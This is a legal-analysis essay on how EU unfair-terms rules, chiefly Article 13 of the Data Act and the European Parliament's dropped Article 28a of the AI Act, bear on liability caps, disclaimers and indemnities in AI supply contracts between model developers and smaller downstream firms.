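# EU Control of Unfair Contract Terms and the Allocation of Liability Along the AI Value Chain

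## How AI supply contracts shift liability to smaller firms

In European Union law, unfairness control makes a contract term non-binding if its content is unfair, even though the party it burdens agreed to it. EU legislators created this control for consumers. More recently they have turned to contracts between businesses, where a large company can impose terms that a small one has no real chance to change. Two provisions matter for artificial intelligence. Article 13 of the Data Act, the EU's 2023 regulation on access to data and its use, is in force. The European Parliament proposed Article 28a of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, in June 2023, but the final Act does not contain it.

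A few companies supply the AI models on which many smaller firms build their products. These suppliers usually write the contracts, which often leave the smaller firm with the losses when something goes wrong.

### One chain, three kinds of liability

*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, outlines an example supply chain for hiring software. A developer uses broad data to train a foundation model, which others can adapt to many tasks. A recruitment-software firm uses the developer's API (the interface by which one company's software calls another's) to adapt the model with data from its own clients. Employers buy the finished service to help them choose between applicants.

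The firms that in turn build, adapt, supply and use such a system form the AI value chain. The model developer is the upstream provider, the software firm is the downstream provider, and the employer is the deployer. The AI Act treats the product as a high-risk system because it screens job applicants. The high-risk category covers sensitive uses and regulated products, and it carries extra duties.

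"Liability" can mean three things in this chain. One is a firm's duties to the state. The AI Act makes the software firm, as provider of a high-risk system, responsible for duties such as risk management and technical documentation. The employer has its own duties, including human oversight, and authorities can fine a firm that fails in its duties. A contract cannot change this, so if the software firm's documentation is missing, the authority can fine the software firm even if the developer promised to supply it.

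Liability can also mean compensation owed to someone outside the contract. A rejected applicant who proves unlawful discrimination has a claim under national equality law. The contract between the software firm and the developer cannot remove this claim, because the applicant is not a party to it.

A software firm that has paid a fine or a settlement may try to recover some or all of the money from the developer whose model caused the problem. Whether it can depends largely on their contract. Brown observes that companies selling AI products will generally bear the legal liability for them, and will then have to ask whether their suppliers should pay some or all of it. The contract cannot transfer the firm's legal duties or extinguish claims against it, but it can determine who finally bears the cost, subject to national rules that may stop a firm from passing on a fine.

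Contract wording can matter in practice even where it has no legal force. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) give an example from data protection law in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*. The EU's Court of Justice has consistently held that the facts outweigh the contract in deciding who is responsible for processing personal data. AI providers nevertheless tend to describe themselves in their agreements as "processors", the role with fewer obligations, and challenging that label takes a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation.

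### The clauses that move the cost

Suppose the software firm pays the developer €30,000 a year. An update to the model makes the hiring tool score older applicants lower. An employer settles the applicants' claims for €400,000 and recovers that sum from the software firm, which then seeks compensation from the developer.

The first obstacle is likely to be an "as is" disclaimer. Contract law often implies a promise that what a business supplies is of reasonable quality and fit for its purpose. The disclaimer removes such promises, so the developer may not have broken any. If the software firm can still prove a breach or negligence, the liability cap limits damages, often to the fees paid over a set period. With a twelve-month cap, the developer owes at most €30,000 and the software firm bears the other €370,000. Most contracts of this kind also exclude certain categories of loss, such as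 lost profits and "consequential" damage. If the settlement counts as an indirect loss, the software firm may not recover even the €30,000.

A customer indemnity is harsher, because it requires the small firm to cover what the large one has to pay, typically when a third party sues. If the rejected applicants sue the developer as well, the software firm may have to pay for the developer's defence and any judgment against the developer.

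The developer usually also keeps a right to change the terms. A firm that has built its product around one model and sold annual subscriptions to that product cannot easily leave when the terms change. Cobbe and colleagues trace this to unequal dependence, since the customer may need the provider for a business-critical function, while the provider has many other customers. Providers can therefore impose take-it-or-leave-it standard agreements, reserve the right to alter or withdraw the service, and disclaim responsibility for the consequences of its use. The customer typically has little information about how the provider trained and tested the model, so it has few means of measuring the risk it takes on.

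### Why business contracts get less protection

A consumer who faced these clauses could ask a court to disregard many of them. A 1993 EU law, Directive 93/13, applies to terms that a trader has not individually negotiated with a consumer. Such a term is unfair, and does not bind the consumer, if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. The directive's annex lists examples of terms that may be unfair, including those that inappropriately limit the consumer's rights when the trader performs badly and those that let the trader alter the contract without a valid reason stated in it. The liability cap and the right to change terms resemble these examples.

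The directive does not protect the recruitment-software firm, because it covers only natural persons acting outside their trade or profession. The starting point between businesses is freedom of contract, so the parties may agree on what they like and courts hold them to it. The usual justification is that companies can take advice, buy insurance and price risk. A supplier that accepts more liability will charge more, and a customer may sensibly prefer the cheaper deal.

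Model developers can reasonably argue for limiting their liability, because they often do not know what customers will do with a general-purpose model, and open-ended liability for every use would be hard to price. The argument is much weaker when the customer cannot get different terms at a price it can afford. Some member states, notably Germany, review standard terms between businesses, but EU law long had no general rule of this kind.

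### What surveys of published terms found

Three groups of researchers have systematically reviewed AI providers' terms and found the clauses in nearly all of them. *Private ordering, generative AI and the ‘platformisation paradigm’* (Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues, 2025) covers the earliest terms, those of 13 generative AI services in January to March 2023. The sample included ChatGPT, Google's Bard, image and video generators, and Chinese, Korean and Russian services.

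The study's table lists the user as liable for copyright infringement for ten services and has "N/a" for the other three (Bard, CLOVA Studio and DeepL). Its text reports that every service placed this liability entirely on the user, but the safer reading is that all ten services with a recorded answer did so. Midjourney warned users who knowingly infringe that "we're going to come find you and collect that money from you", and OpenAI required ChatGPT users to indemnify it. No service acknowledged that infringement might stem from its own training of the model.

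Edwards and colleagues call their results qualitative, and the results are indirect evidence about the recruitment-software firm. They considered studying downstream firms that build on foundation models, but could not obtain the terms of Harvey AI, a legal-services company, and struggled to find out which other firms used such a model. They describe access to business-to-business terms as a key problem. They also note that these exclusions and indemnities may be invalid in consumer contracts in many jurisdictions, provided the user has the resources to challenge them.

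*Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023), by the Future of Life Institute, examines terms that would apply to downstream companies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, tested a claim from the debate over the AI Act that regulating only the end of the chain would be enough, because small firms would then demand guarantees from their suppliers. It compared the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI in October 2023. All five supplied their services "as is", disclaimed warranties and excluded most types of damages. The institute writes that all five also capped their liability, at $200 or less or at the price paid, but its table marks a cap for only four and leaves Meta blank. Four required an indemnity from users who broke the terms. Anthropic went furthest, requiring businesses to indemnify it against essentially any claim connected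 with their access to its models, whether or not they had broken the terms. The institute was arguing for a position, but its clause-by-clause table supports its main finding that none of the five offered the guarantees the claim relied on.

Newman and Sawicki (2026) made the largest count, covering 86 products, in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*. They selected the products, after exclusions, from a venture-capital firm's list of the fifty most-visited generative AI web products and a law firm's list of products that interested its clients. Research assistants downloaded the terms between January and May 2025. At least two assistants coded each set of terms, and the authors resolved the differences.

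| Clause in the terms | Products (of 86) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Provider excludes or limits warranties | 84 | 97.7% |
| Provider excludes categories of damages | 83 | 96.5% |
| Provider alone may change the terms | 76 | 88.4% |
| User must indemnify the provider | 75 | 87.2% |
| Provider excludes negligence claims | 73 | 84.9% |
| Terms fix or cap the amount of damages | 72 | 83.7% |
| Provider indemnifies the user for infringing outputs | 2 | 2.3% |

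The indemnities are common and broad. Of the 75 indemnities, 80% apply to claims arising from use of the service generally, so a user can owe money without having broken any rule. Liability caps set only as a fixed sum ranged from $50 to $500.

These figures do not apply directly to a firm that licenses a model to build on. Newman and Sawicki left out the AI cloud platforms of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and dropped four enterprise products because their suppliers typically rely on private documents alongside any public terms. They therefore mostly measured the contracts offered to ordinary users. They also note that OpenAI's promise to cover copyright claims against customers applies only to its enterprise and API customers, which suggests that paying businesses get different terms.

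### What large providers offer business customers now

Near the end of 2023, Anthropic joined Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Adobe and IBM in protecting customers against intellectual property claims over AI outputs, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *Anthropic joins the party offers copyright shield to enterprise AI customers*. The commentary adds that users of free versions generally get no such cover. Anthropic's contracts no longer contain the one-sided indemnity that the Future of Life Institute found.

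Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the current contract for business customers, each side indemnifies the other against certain claims. Anthropic will defend a paying customer against claims that the customer's authorised use of the service, or the resulting output, violates someone's intellectual property, including claims about the data on which Anthropic trained the model. The customer must defend Anthropic against claims related to the customer's inputs or to use that breaks Anthropic's policies. Each side's other liability is capped at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months and excludes indirect losses and lost profits. Anthropic provides the service "as is". It may change the terms 30 days after posting the new version, or immediately if the law has changed. For customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, Irish law governs and a sole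 arbitrator in Dublin decides disputes. For other customers, Californian law governs and arbitration takes place in San Francisco.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, contain a similar indemnity against claims that outputs infringe intellectual property. It covers API customers and customers on the ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans; the clause does not mention ChatGPT Business. Beta services carry no indemnity. Customers are also responsible for the actions that OpenAI's agentic features take on their behalf.

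The indemnity is a real improvement for the recruitment-software firm, but it leaves large gaps. Both companies withhold it where the claim arises from modifying their output or combining it with other suppliers' technology, which downstream providers do routinely. More importantly, the indemnity covers only intellectual property claims. It does not cover a discrimination settlement, a fine under the AI Act or a refund to a dissatisfied employer, and under Anthropic's terms any claim for such a loss is subject to the disclaimer, the exclusion of indirect losses and the twelve-month cap.

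The cap applies to both parties, but it helps the developer more because the software firm is more likely to suffer a loss many times the annual fee. The cap does not apply to the indemnities. If a rejected applicant sued Anthropic over its model's handling of a CV, the claim would arguably relate to the customer's input, in which case the software firm's duty to pay would be unlimited, except to the extent that the claim arose from Anthropic's own violation of the law.

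A large customer might be able to negotiate better terms. IAPP's *Contracting around AI reading the fine print*, an article from a professional association for privacy specialists, notes that customers can choose more expensive enterprise plans with higher liability caps. Brown expects smaller firms to have less room to negotiate, because upstream suppliers will often be larger and more powerful, and downstream firms may have limited ability to obtain custom contracts, as has already happened in cloud computing. This judgement, from a rapid review of the literature, is plausible, but the three surveys cannot confirm it because they were based on documents and collected no evidence from small firms on whether they had tried to bargain. Whether a firm tried also matters legally, since Article 13 of the Data Act protects a business only against a term whose content it could not influence despite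 an attempt to negotiate.

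## Article 13 of the Data Act: when a term imposed on another business is unfair

Article 13, the only article in Chapter IV of the Data Act, makes an unfair term non-binding when one business has imposed it on another, but only if the term relates to data. A court would therefore have to decide whether the article covers a term before considering whether the term is fair.

Suppose a small software firm pays a weather-station operator €20,000 a year for measurements, which it uses to train a tool for forecasting crop yields. The operator's standard contract caps its liability at one year's fee, with no exceptions.

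### Which terms a court can review

Article 13 applies only to terms about access to and use of data, or about liability and remedies for breaching or ending "data related obligations" (official text, EUR-Lex). "Data" covers almost anything in digital form, including sound and video (Inside Privacy, Covington's blog). The contract can be in any sector, and data need not be its main subject. *The EU Data Act's Unfair Terms Rules*, by the law firm Maples Group, mentions data provisions in contracts for logistics, advertising, loans and cloud computing. Riis's *EU Regulation on Unfair and Non-transparent Terms in B2B Contracts* (Nordic Commercial Law Review, 2025) adds software contracts, because customers are likely to generate data by using the software.

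Recital 60 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) confines review to the parts of the contract related to making data available. General liability clauses are covered only so far as they relate to data obligations, as Maples Group notes, so the same clause can be reviewable for one breach but not another. A court can review the weather company's liability cap if the company delivers corrupted measurements, but not if staff training included in the same contract is poor. For an AI model licence, whether a court can review such a cap therefore depends on whether the defect in the model relates to a data obligation.

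The recital should not be read too narrowly, though, because three items on the grey list concern data that the weaker party provides or generates. The article must therefore also cover what a supplier does with its customer's data.

### The customer has to ask

Article 13 applies only if the supplier imposed the term unilaterally, meaning that the supplier put it forward and the customer tried to negotiate it but could not influence its content. A customer who accepts the standard terms without trying to negotiate gets no protection under Article 13, however one-sided they are. Nor does a customer who negotiated a clause and then agreed to an amended version. Directive 93/13, by contrast, does not require consumers to have tried to negotiate.

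Both Article 13 and recital 59 refer to an attempt to negotiate, though Maples Group describes the test more generously, as whether meaningful negotiation was available. According to *Unfair contractual terms*, guidance from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator, a request to change the clause is enough, whether or not there was any real willingness to negotiate.

The supplier has the burden of proving that it did not impose the term. According to Riis, it can do so by showing either that the customer never tried to negotiate or that the parties negotiated the term and amended it. The first may be easy to show when the customer signed up online, because the record will contain a click and no correspondence. A small firm that expects a refusal should still ask in writing to negotiate before it accepts.

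Even an imposed term is exempt from review if it reflects mandatory EU law, or EU rules that would apply if the contract did not address the matter. The exemption refers only to EU law, so a clause copied from a national statute does not automatically qualify. Courts also cannot review terms that define the contract's main subject matter, and they cannot decide whether the price is too high for the data supplied. The software firm could not use Article 13 to argue that €20,000 is too much, or that a contract for daily measurements should have provided hourly ones.

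### The black list and the grey list

A term on the black list is always unfair. The law presumes that a term on the grey list is unfair, but the party that imposed it can rebut the presumption by showing that the term is fair in the particular case.

| Subject | Black list: always unfair | Grey list: presumed unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Liability and remedies | Excluding or limiting the imposing party's liability for intentional acts or gross negligence; excluding the other party's remedies for non-performance, or the imposing party's liability for breach | Inappropriately limiting remedies or liability; extending the other party's liability |
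| Power to decide | Giving the imposing party the sole right to decide whether the data conform to the contract, or to interpret any term | None |
| The other party's data | None | Using its data in a way that significantly harms its legitimate interests; preventing it from using, or adequately exploiting, data it provided or generated; preventing it from obtaining a copy during the contract or within a reasonable period afterwards |
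| Termination | None | Preventing the other party from ending the contract within a reasonable period; letting the imposing party end it at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds |
| Unilateral change | None | Letting the imposing party substantially change the price, or the nature, format, quality or quantity of the data, where the contract specifies no valid reason and no right to terminate |

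A term falls under either list if it has an effect described there, whatever its wording. The weather company's cap does not mention gross negligence, but it applies to every claim, so it also limits liability for gross negligence and falls under the black list.

If the company redrafts the cap so that it no longer applies to intentional acts or gross negligence, the cap is judged under the grey list, which covers only limits that are "inappropriate". The presumption of unfairness is therefore weaker than it looks, because the supplier has nothing to rebut until a court has decided that the cap goes too far. Recital 61 also favours suppliers, since it describes the vast majority of one-sided terms, including those normal in business contracts, as an ordinary expression of contractual freedom, which continues to apply. The boundary between the lists is also uncertain. A clause that rules out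 compensation for lost profits could count as excluding liability, which the law always treats as unfair, or only as limiting it.

The item on unilateral change covers only the price and the data to be shared, and does not mention changes to the liability clause itself. In a contract with no end date, the supplier may reserve the right to change the terms if the contract states a valid reason and requires reasonable notice, and the customer can leave at no cost. A court judging whether notice of termination was too short must consider whether the customer could switch to a comparable service and what the termination would cost the customer.

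### Terms on neither list

A term outside both lists is unfair only if using it "grossly deviates from good commercial practice" in dealings over data and is also contrary to good faith and fair dealing. Recital 61 gives one example, a term that objectively impairs the weaker party's ability to protect its legitimate commercial interest in the data. Under Recital 62, the lists should serve as a yardstick for the general test. The general test sets a higher bar than the "significant imbalance" that is enough in consumer contracts, so Inside Privacy expects courts to have less discretion than under the consumer directive.

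The test depends heavily on what "good" means. If courts took it to mean whatever suppliers usually do, the warranty disclaimers that Newman and Sawicki found in nearly every set of AI terms would pass simply because they are common. That reading seems wrong, since the black list makes certain clauses unfair no matter how many suppliers use them. But because a term must deviate "grossly" from good practice to be unfair, many harsh and widespread terms could still pass.

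### What happens to an unfair term

An unfair term does not bind the business on which the other party imposed it. The remaining terms stay in force if the unfair one is severable. The parties cannot agree to exclude or vary Article 13.

If the weather company's gross negligence corrupts the measurements and costs the software firm €150,000, removing the cap lets the firm claim the whole sum instead of €20,000. Article 13 removes the supplier's contractual defence but does not create a claim, so the firm still has to prove the breach and the loss under the national law that governs the contract.

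According to the Bundesnetzagentur, a court generally may not trim an excessive clause to something acceptable and must set aside the whole term. The stronger party therefore bears the risk of overreaching and has less incentive to try. On that reading, the original cap would disappear even for ordinary negligence. Riis is less definite, because national law determines what "not binding" means, and courts in Denmark, Sweden and Finland may amend an unfair term as well as set it aside. A Danish court might therefore raise a cap that a German court would strike out. The EU's Court of Justice has held in consumer cases that national courts may not rewrite unfair terms, but whether it would extend this to the Data Act is an open question.

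### From small firms to all enterprises

The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have protected only SMEs. The Commission argued that unequal bargaining power particularly harms smaller firms, which may have to accept whatever terms they are offered. A rule limited to SMEs also interferes less with contracts between companies that can protect their own interests.

European Sources Online dates the proposal to 23 February 2022, the informal agreement between Parliament and Council to 27 June 2023, and publication of the final Act to 22 December 2023. By then the protection covered every enterprise because, according to Recital 58 of the final Act, contractual imbalances harm all enterprises "without a meaningful ability to negotiate". Recital 59 still calls contractual freedom essential, but protects it by limiting review to imposed terms, whatever the customer's size.

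The final version fits the problem better, since a company with 300 employees can depend on a data supplier as heavily as one with 30. But it also disadvantages small suppliers. If a start-up refuses to change its standard data terms for a bank, the bank can invoke Article 13 against it.

Article 13 has applied since 12 September 2025 to contracts concluded after that date. From 12 September 2027 it will also apply to older contracts that have no fixed end or run until at least 11 January 2034. It will never apply to a three-year contract signed in August 2025, but it will apply from 2027 to a rolling subscription signed that month.

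### The objection that the test is too vague

Riis argues that EU legislators should have waited before adopting a standard this open. Earlier EU rules on business contracts mostly required specific results. The 1986 directive on commercial agents, for example, sets minimum notice periods that the parties cannot shorten. Since 2019, legislators have relied more on broad standards, partly because they were regulating new kinds of contract and had little experience of which terms cause problems.

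To judge these standards, Riis borrows a test from the Norwegian jurist Ragnar Knoph, who wrote in 1939 that an open standard works better when its wording is clear and when the people applying it share a legal culture. Riis finds both missing. Danish business contracts commonly cap liability, for instance, so a presumption against "inappropriate" caps gives a Danish supplier little guidance. National approaches also differ widely. Germany reviews business terms extensively, Ireland leaves them to general common-law rules, and the Nordic countries are somewhere in between. Courts may therefore reach different results on identical clauses, and suppliers unsure whether their caps will be upheld may charge more for data.

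Supporters of the article can answer that the two lists supplement the general test. According to recital 62, the lists are meant to provide legal certainty, and they do settle some points, such as gross negligence. German law also combines a general test with examples. Riis concedes, too, that the Court of Justice has interpreted the consumer directive relatively specifically, so rulings could narrow the differences over time.

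The Commission's model contractual terms are also meant to help. The Data Act required the Commission to recommend non-binding models for data-sharing contracts before 12 September 2025. DLA Piper's *Expert Group on B2B Data Sharing and Cloud Computing Contracts* (2025) describes an expert group's final report, published on 2 April that year, which contains model terms that parties can adapt. The Commission missed the deadline. On 19 November it approved the content of a draft recommendation and left formal adoption until all the language versions were ready (European Commission, 2025). BCLP's *EU Data Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the templates are aimed particularly at SMEs.

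A small firm can use a model clause as a counter-proposal, which would also document its attempt to negotiate. It is more doubtful that the model clauses make the unfairness test more precise. Riis examined the April draft and found many provisions worded too broadly to be of much help to a court deciding a particular case, probably because they had to suit many sectors and 27 national legal systems.

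The objection is strongest against the grey-list item on liability and the general test, which are also the provisions most likely to matter to a firm facing an ordinary liability cap. It is much weaker against the black list. Waiting for more experience would also have left weaker firms bearing the losses in countries without their own review of business terms.

### Who enforces the article

Affected businesses will probably have to do most of the enforcement themselves, in national courts. A firm can rely on Article 13 as a defence if a supplier sues it under an unfair indemnity. To recover more than a liability cap allows, it normally has to bring the claim itself, which is more expensive.

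Each member state must also designate a competent authority, which can handle complaints, investigate and impose penalties under national rules. It is unclear how far these powers help with unfair terms, because Article 13 makes an unfair term non-binding but does not expressly forbid anyone to use it. The Act also lets data protection authorities impose fines at the level set by the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, for breaches of Chapters II, III and V, but this provision does not mention Chapter IV, which contains Article 13.

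Certified dispute settlement bodies offer a cheaper way to resolve some data-sharing disputes, including those over terms when the law requires a company to make data available. They must decide within 90 days, but their decision is binding only if both parties agreed to that beforehand.

Case law offers little guidance on Article 13 so far. Riis's analysis, published in November 2025, cites no ruling on it and draws on consumer cases instead. By then, Article 13 had applied for about two and a half months, and only to new contracts.

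### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity. It would change much of the Data Act, including the rules on trade secrets, public authorities' access to company data, and cloud switching, but not Article 13. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2025) marked the proposed changes on the text of the Act, and Article 13 keeps its current wording in that version.

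The proposal would also repeal the Platform-to-Business Regulation, a 2019 law that requires online platforms to give business users clear terms. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026), dated 5 June, opposes the repeal, arguing that newer platform laws do not fully replace the regulation's safeguards for smaller businesses. None of the draft's 68 amendments concerns Article 13.

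Member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's press release *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that negotiations with Parliament were to follow. In an article of 17 November, listed on the German news site netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus*, Muna Turki still treats the package as a proposal. Article 13 therefore applies in late 2026 as adopted in 2023.

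The Data Act's review clause could also lead to changes in the lists. The clause, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XI*, calls for an assessment of whether the list of unfair terms is still up to date given new business practices and the pace of innovation.

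## Article 28a: the European Parliament's proposed rule for AI contracts

Article 28a would have applied an unfairness test to contracts for components of AI systems, but only if the system was high-risk and the protected party was a small firm. Article 13 of the Data Act requires a link to data, whereas Article 28a would have let a court review the liability cap in a model licence without first finding a data obligation.

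### Origin in Parliament

Article 28a was new to the AI Act, as the Commission's 2021 proposal had no rule on unfair terms (law firm summary by bpv Grigorescu, *New amendments to the proposal for a regulation on artificial intelligence*). The rule reached the full Parliament in a joint report by the internal market and civil liberties committees, with Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache as rapporteurs (minutes of the vote, European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023).

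The European Parliament (2023) adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023. The vote was 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The summary covers banned practices and generative AI at some length but does not mention Article 28a.

The drafters almost certainly worked from the Data Act, which Parliament and the Council were negotiating at the time. The definition of an imposed term and much of the black list are nearly identical in the two texts. One test in Article 28a also protects a firm's interest in "the information in question", a phrase that makes sense only as an adaptation of a rule about data, because nothing earlier in the article refers to information.

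### How it compares with Article 13

The table compares the law in force with Amendment 398, which contains Article 28a, as published on EUR-Lex.

| Point | Article 13 of the Data Act | Article 28a as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Protected firms | Any enterprise | SMEs and start-ups |
| Terms covered | Access to and use of data; liability and remedies for data obligations | Supply of tools, services, components or processes "used or integrated" in a high-risk AI system; remedies for breach or termination of related obligations |
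| General test | Gross deviation from good commercial practice, contrary to good faith and fair dealing | The same test, or harm to the firm's ability to protect its commercial interest in the information, or a significant imbalance |
| Black list | Yes | Yes, with technical documentation and information in place of data |
| Grey list | Yes | No |
| Price and main subject matter | Exempt from review | No exemption |
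| Passing on AI Act penalties | No rule | Always unfair |
| Agreeing to exclude the article | Forbidden | No rule |
| Older contracts | Covered from September 2027 if open-ended or long-running | Businesses must "review" them within three years |

Article 28a does not mention models, but recital 60 of the same text includes pre-trained models among the things firms supply along the chain and mentions access through an API. A foundation model would therefore very probably have counted as a component or a service.

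Whether a contract could be reviewed depended more on what the customer built with the model. The same API contract would have been open to review if the customer made a tool for screening job applicants, but not if it made a translation app. A developer that uses one standard contract with thousands of firms may not know which of them are building high-risk systems. It could have responded by charging more for such uses or by prohibiting them, and a prohibition would have left some of the small firms the rule was meant to protect without access to the model.

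The black list would have invalidated the harshest terms, such as an exclusion of liability for gross negligence. It would also have stopped a supplier from reserving the sole right to decide whether its technical documentation met the contract. The downstream provider needs that documentation to show that its own system complies with the AI Act.

Everything else depended on the general test, where Parliament departed furthest from the Data Act. Article 28a listed three alternatives, and a term that met any one of them was unfair. One of them, significant imbalance, comes from consumer law, where the imbalance must also be contrary to good faith and to the consumer's detriment. Article 28a attached the words "contrary to good faith and fair dealing" only to the test of commercial practice, so a significant imbalance was enough by itself. Read literally, the article would have required a small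 company to prove less than a consumer must.

A court would probably not have gone that far, because under recital 60d the criteria apply only to "excessive" terms that abuse a stronger bargaining position, and most one-sided business terms remain valid. Even so, the imbalance test would have helped customers challenge ordinary liability caps. A customer could have pointed to the gap between the cap and its likely losses, without having to show that the cap grossly deviated from what other suppliers do.

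Article 28a had no grey list, though its imbalance test partly made up for this. Under Article 13, a supplier has to defend any term on the grey list. Under Article 28a, the supplier had to prove only that it had not imposed the term, and the customer would normally have had to show why a term outside the black list was unfair. Article 28a also had no specific rule on short notice of termination or unilateral price changes.

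The lack of an exemption for price is harder to defend. A small firm could have argued that the fee for a model created a significant imbalance, and the article did not prevent a court from considering that argument. EU consumer law generally stops courts from reviewing the price if the term is clear, because judges have no good way to decide what a product should cost. Recital 60d would have discouraged such claims, but an express exemption like the one in the Data Act would have been safer.

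### Procedure and older contracts

As under the Data Act, the article protected the small firm only if it had tried to negotiate, and the rest of the contract stayed in force if it was severable from the unfair term. A term that arose from applicable EU law could not be unfair. The party that supplied a term could not argue that the term was unfair.

Article 28a covered new contracts from the day the AI Act entered into force. That was 1 August 2024, so if the article had been adopted unchanged, it would have applied to contracts signed after that date, and businesses would have had until August 2027 to review older ones. The text does not specify what should follow from a review, or provide that an unfair term in an older contract stops binding the small firm, so a supplier could have reviewed its contracts and changed nothing.

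Parliament also wanted the Commission to review the list of unfair terms regularly and update it if necessary. But Article 28a is not among the provisions in Parliament's text that let the Commission amend the Act by itself, so adding a term to the list would probably have needed new legislation. Guidelines would have been quicker, and a proposed Article 82b required the Commission to write them for Articles 28 to 28b, with particular attention to SMEs.

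### Two uncertain cases

Article 28a might not protect an employer with 40 staff that buys finished recruitment software and uses it without modification. The employer is a deployer of a high-risk system and may have had as little say over the contract as the software firm had over its model licence. But it has bought the system itself, which is not obviously a component "used or integrated in" a high-risk AI system.

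The employer could answer that hosting, updates and support are services used in the system, and that recital 60a is meant to protect small firms from take-it-or-leave-it terms. The narrower reading is stronger because recital 60 describes components that a provider incorporates into its system, and the neighbouring Article 28(2a) covers agreements between that provider and its suppliers. Parliament also named deployers in its ban on contracts that shift penalties, which suggests that it would have named them in Article 28a if it had meant to cover their purchases. Small deployers would probably have had little protection beyond that ban.

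In the other case, a 15-person company labels medical images for a large manufacturer of diagnostic software, whose purchasing conditions make the labelling company liable for any defect in the finished product. Article 28a protects an SME from terms "concerning the supply" of a component, whether the SME is buying or selling, so the labelling company could have challenged the clause.

Recital 60a, however, makes an exception for small firms "owned or sub-contracted by" an enterprise that can compensate the subcontractor appropriately. The labelling company may well be a subcontractor of a manufacturer that could afford to do so. The article itself has no such exception, and under the Court of Justice's case law a recital cannot override the operative text. The company should therefore still have been protected, although the manufacturer could have cited the recital in court.

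Protecting small firms on both sides avoids a weakness of Article 13, which lets a bank challenge a start-up's standard terms. It also suits the value chain better than a rule that protects only customers, since the upstream firm does not always have more bargaining power. The drawback is that the size limit left out a company with 300 employees unless it could call itself a start-up, a word the article does not define.

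### The ban on shifting penalties

Article 28a also made a term unfair if it shifted AI Act penalties, or the related litigation costs, from one party to another. Article 13 has no such rule. Under Parliament's text, these penalties could reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher, for breaching the rules on data governance or transparency in high-risk systems. Most other breaches, including those by foundation-model providers, carried fines of up to €10 million or 2%.

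Article 28a refers to Article 71(8) for this ban, but the EUR-Lex text puts it in Article 71(8a), apparently because the drafters did not update the cross-reference. Under that paragraph, contract clauses and other burden-sharing agreements between providers and distributors, importers, deployers or other third parties could not cover penalties or "associated litigation costs and indemnification claims". Recital 84 has a similar rule for penalties and litigation costs but does not mention indemnification.

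Article 71(8a) was much broader than Article 28a because it applied to firms of any size and to terms they had freely negotiated. For SMEs, Article 28a added explicitly that the imposed term would not bind them. If an authority had fined a model developer for failing to examine its training data for bias, for example, the developer could not have used a customer indemnity to recover the fine from a small software firm.

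The usual argument for such a ban is deterrence, since a company that can pass its fines to customers has less reason to obey the law. The objection is that the fined company may not be the one best able to prevent the breach. Parliament partly met this objection by giving foundation-model providers their own duties, so that an authority could fine them directly for their own failures.

But the wider ban could also have hurt small firms. Most of the duties for a high-risk system fall on the provider of the finished product, so the software firm is often more likely to be fined than the model's developer. If the developer's model was the cause, Article 71(8a) would have stopped the firm from relying on the developer's promise to reimburse the fine, even if the developer had made it willingly. It is unclear whether the firm could still have claimed the fine as ordinary damages for breach of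 contract. The narrower rule in Article 28a, which protects only SMEs and only against terms imposed on them, would have served small firms better on its own.

The meaning of "indemnification claims" is also uncertain. The word "associated" probably limits it to claims connected with penalties. Without that limit, the ban could have covered indemnities for compensation owed to people harmed by an AI system, which would have changed the whole allocation of losses along the value chain.

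### What the negotiators kept

Parliament took Article 28a into its negotiations with the Council, which ended in a political agreement in December 2023. The Act adopted in 2024 contains neither Article 28a nor the general ban on shifting penalties. National law determines whether a firm may pass on a fine by contract.

Parliament and the Council agreed on the Data Act less than two weeks after the June vote, and negotiators may have dropped Article 28a because they thought the Data Act's new rule on unfair business terms was enough. They may also have felt that contract law did not belong in an act built mainly on product-safety rules. Both explanations are conjecture, and the first would have been a poor reason to drop the article because the Data Act does not cover AI supply contracts as such.

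Article 25(4) is the only part of Parliament's plan for these contracts that remains in the final Act. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model.

This gives the small firm a reason to ask for documentation, and the supplier a legal duty to put something in writing. It does not control the rest of the contract, so a supplier can promise full technical documentation but cap its liability for withholding it at one year's fees. Both parties must also have an agreement, so a small provider that cannot get its supplier to sign one risks being in breach itself.

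Article 25(4) also allows the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, to recommend voluntary model terms. Parliament's version would have required the Commission to develop them and to aim for "balanced contractual rights and obligations, consistent with each party's level of control". The final Act sets no deadline, so small firms don't know when to expect a template.

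### The 2026 AI omnibus

A separate part of the Commission's simplification package, the Digital Omnibus on AI, does amend Article 25. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, March 2026) reported that Parliament's officials had provisionally agreed to extend duties to cooperate to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable.

The European Parliament's resulting position, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), concerned Article 25(2). Under that paragraph, when a firm turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one and so becomes its provider, the original provider must cooperate by supplying information and technical access. Parliament wanted to extend this duty to any company whose general-purpose model another firm integrates into a high-risk system, much as it had in 2023.

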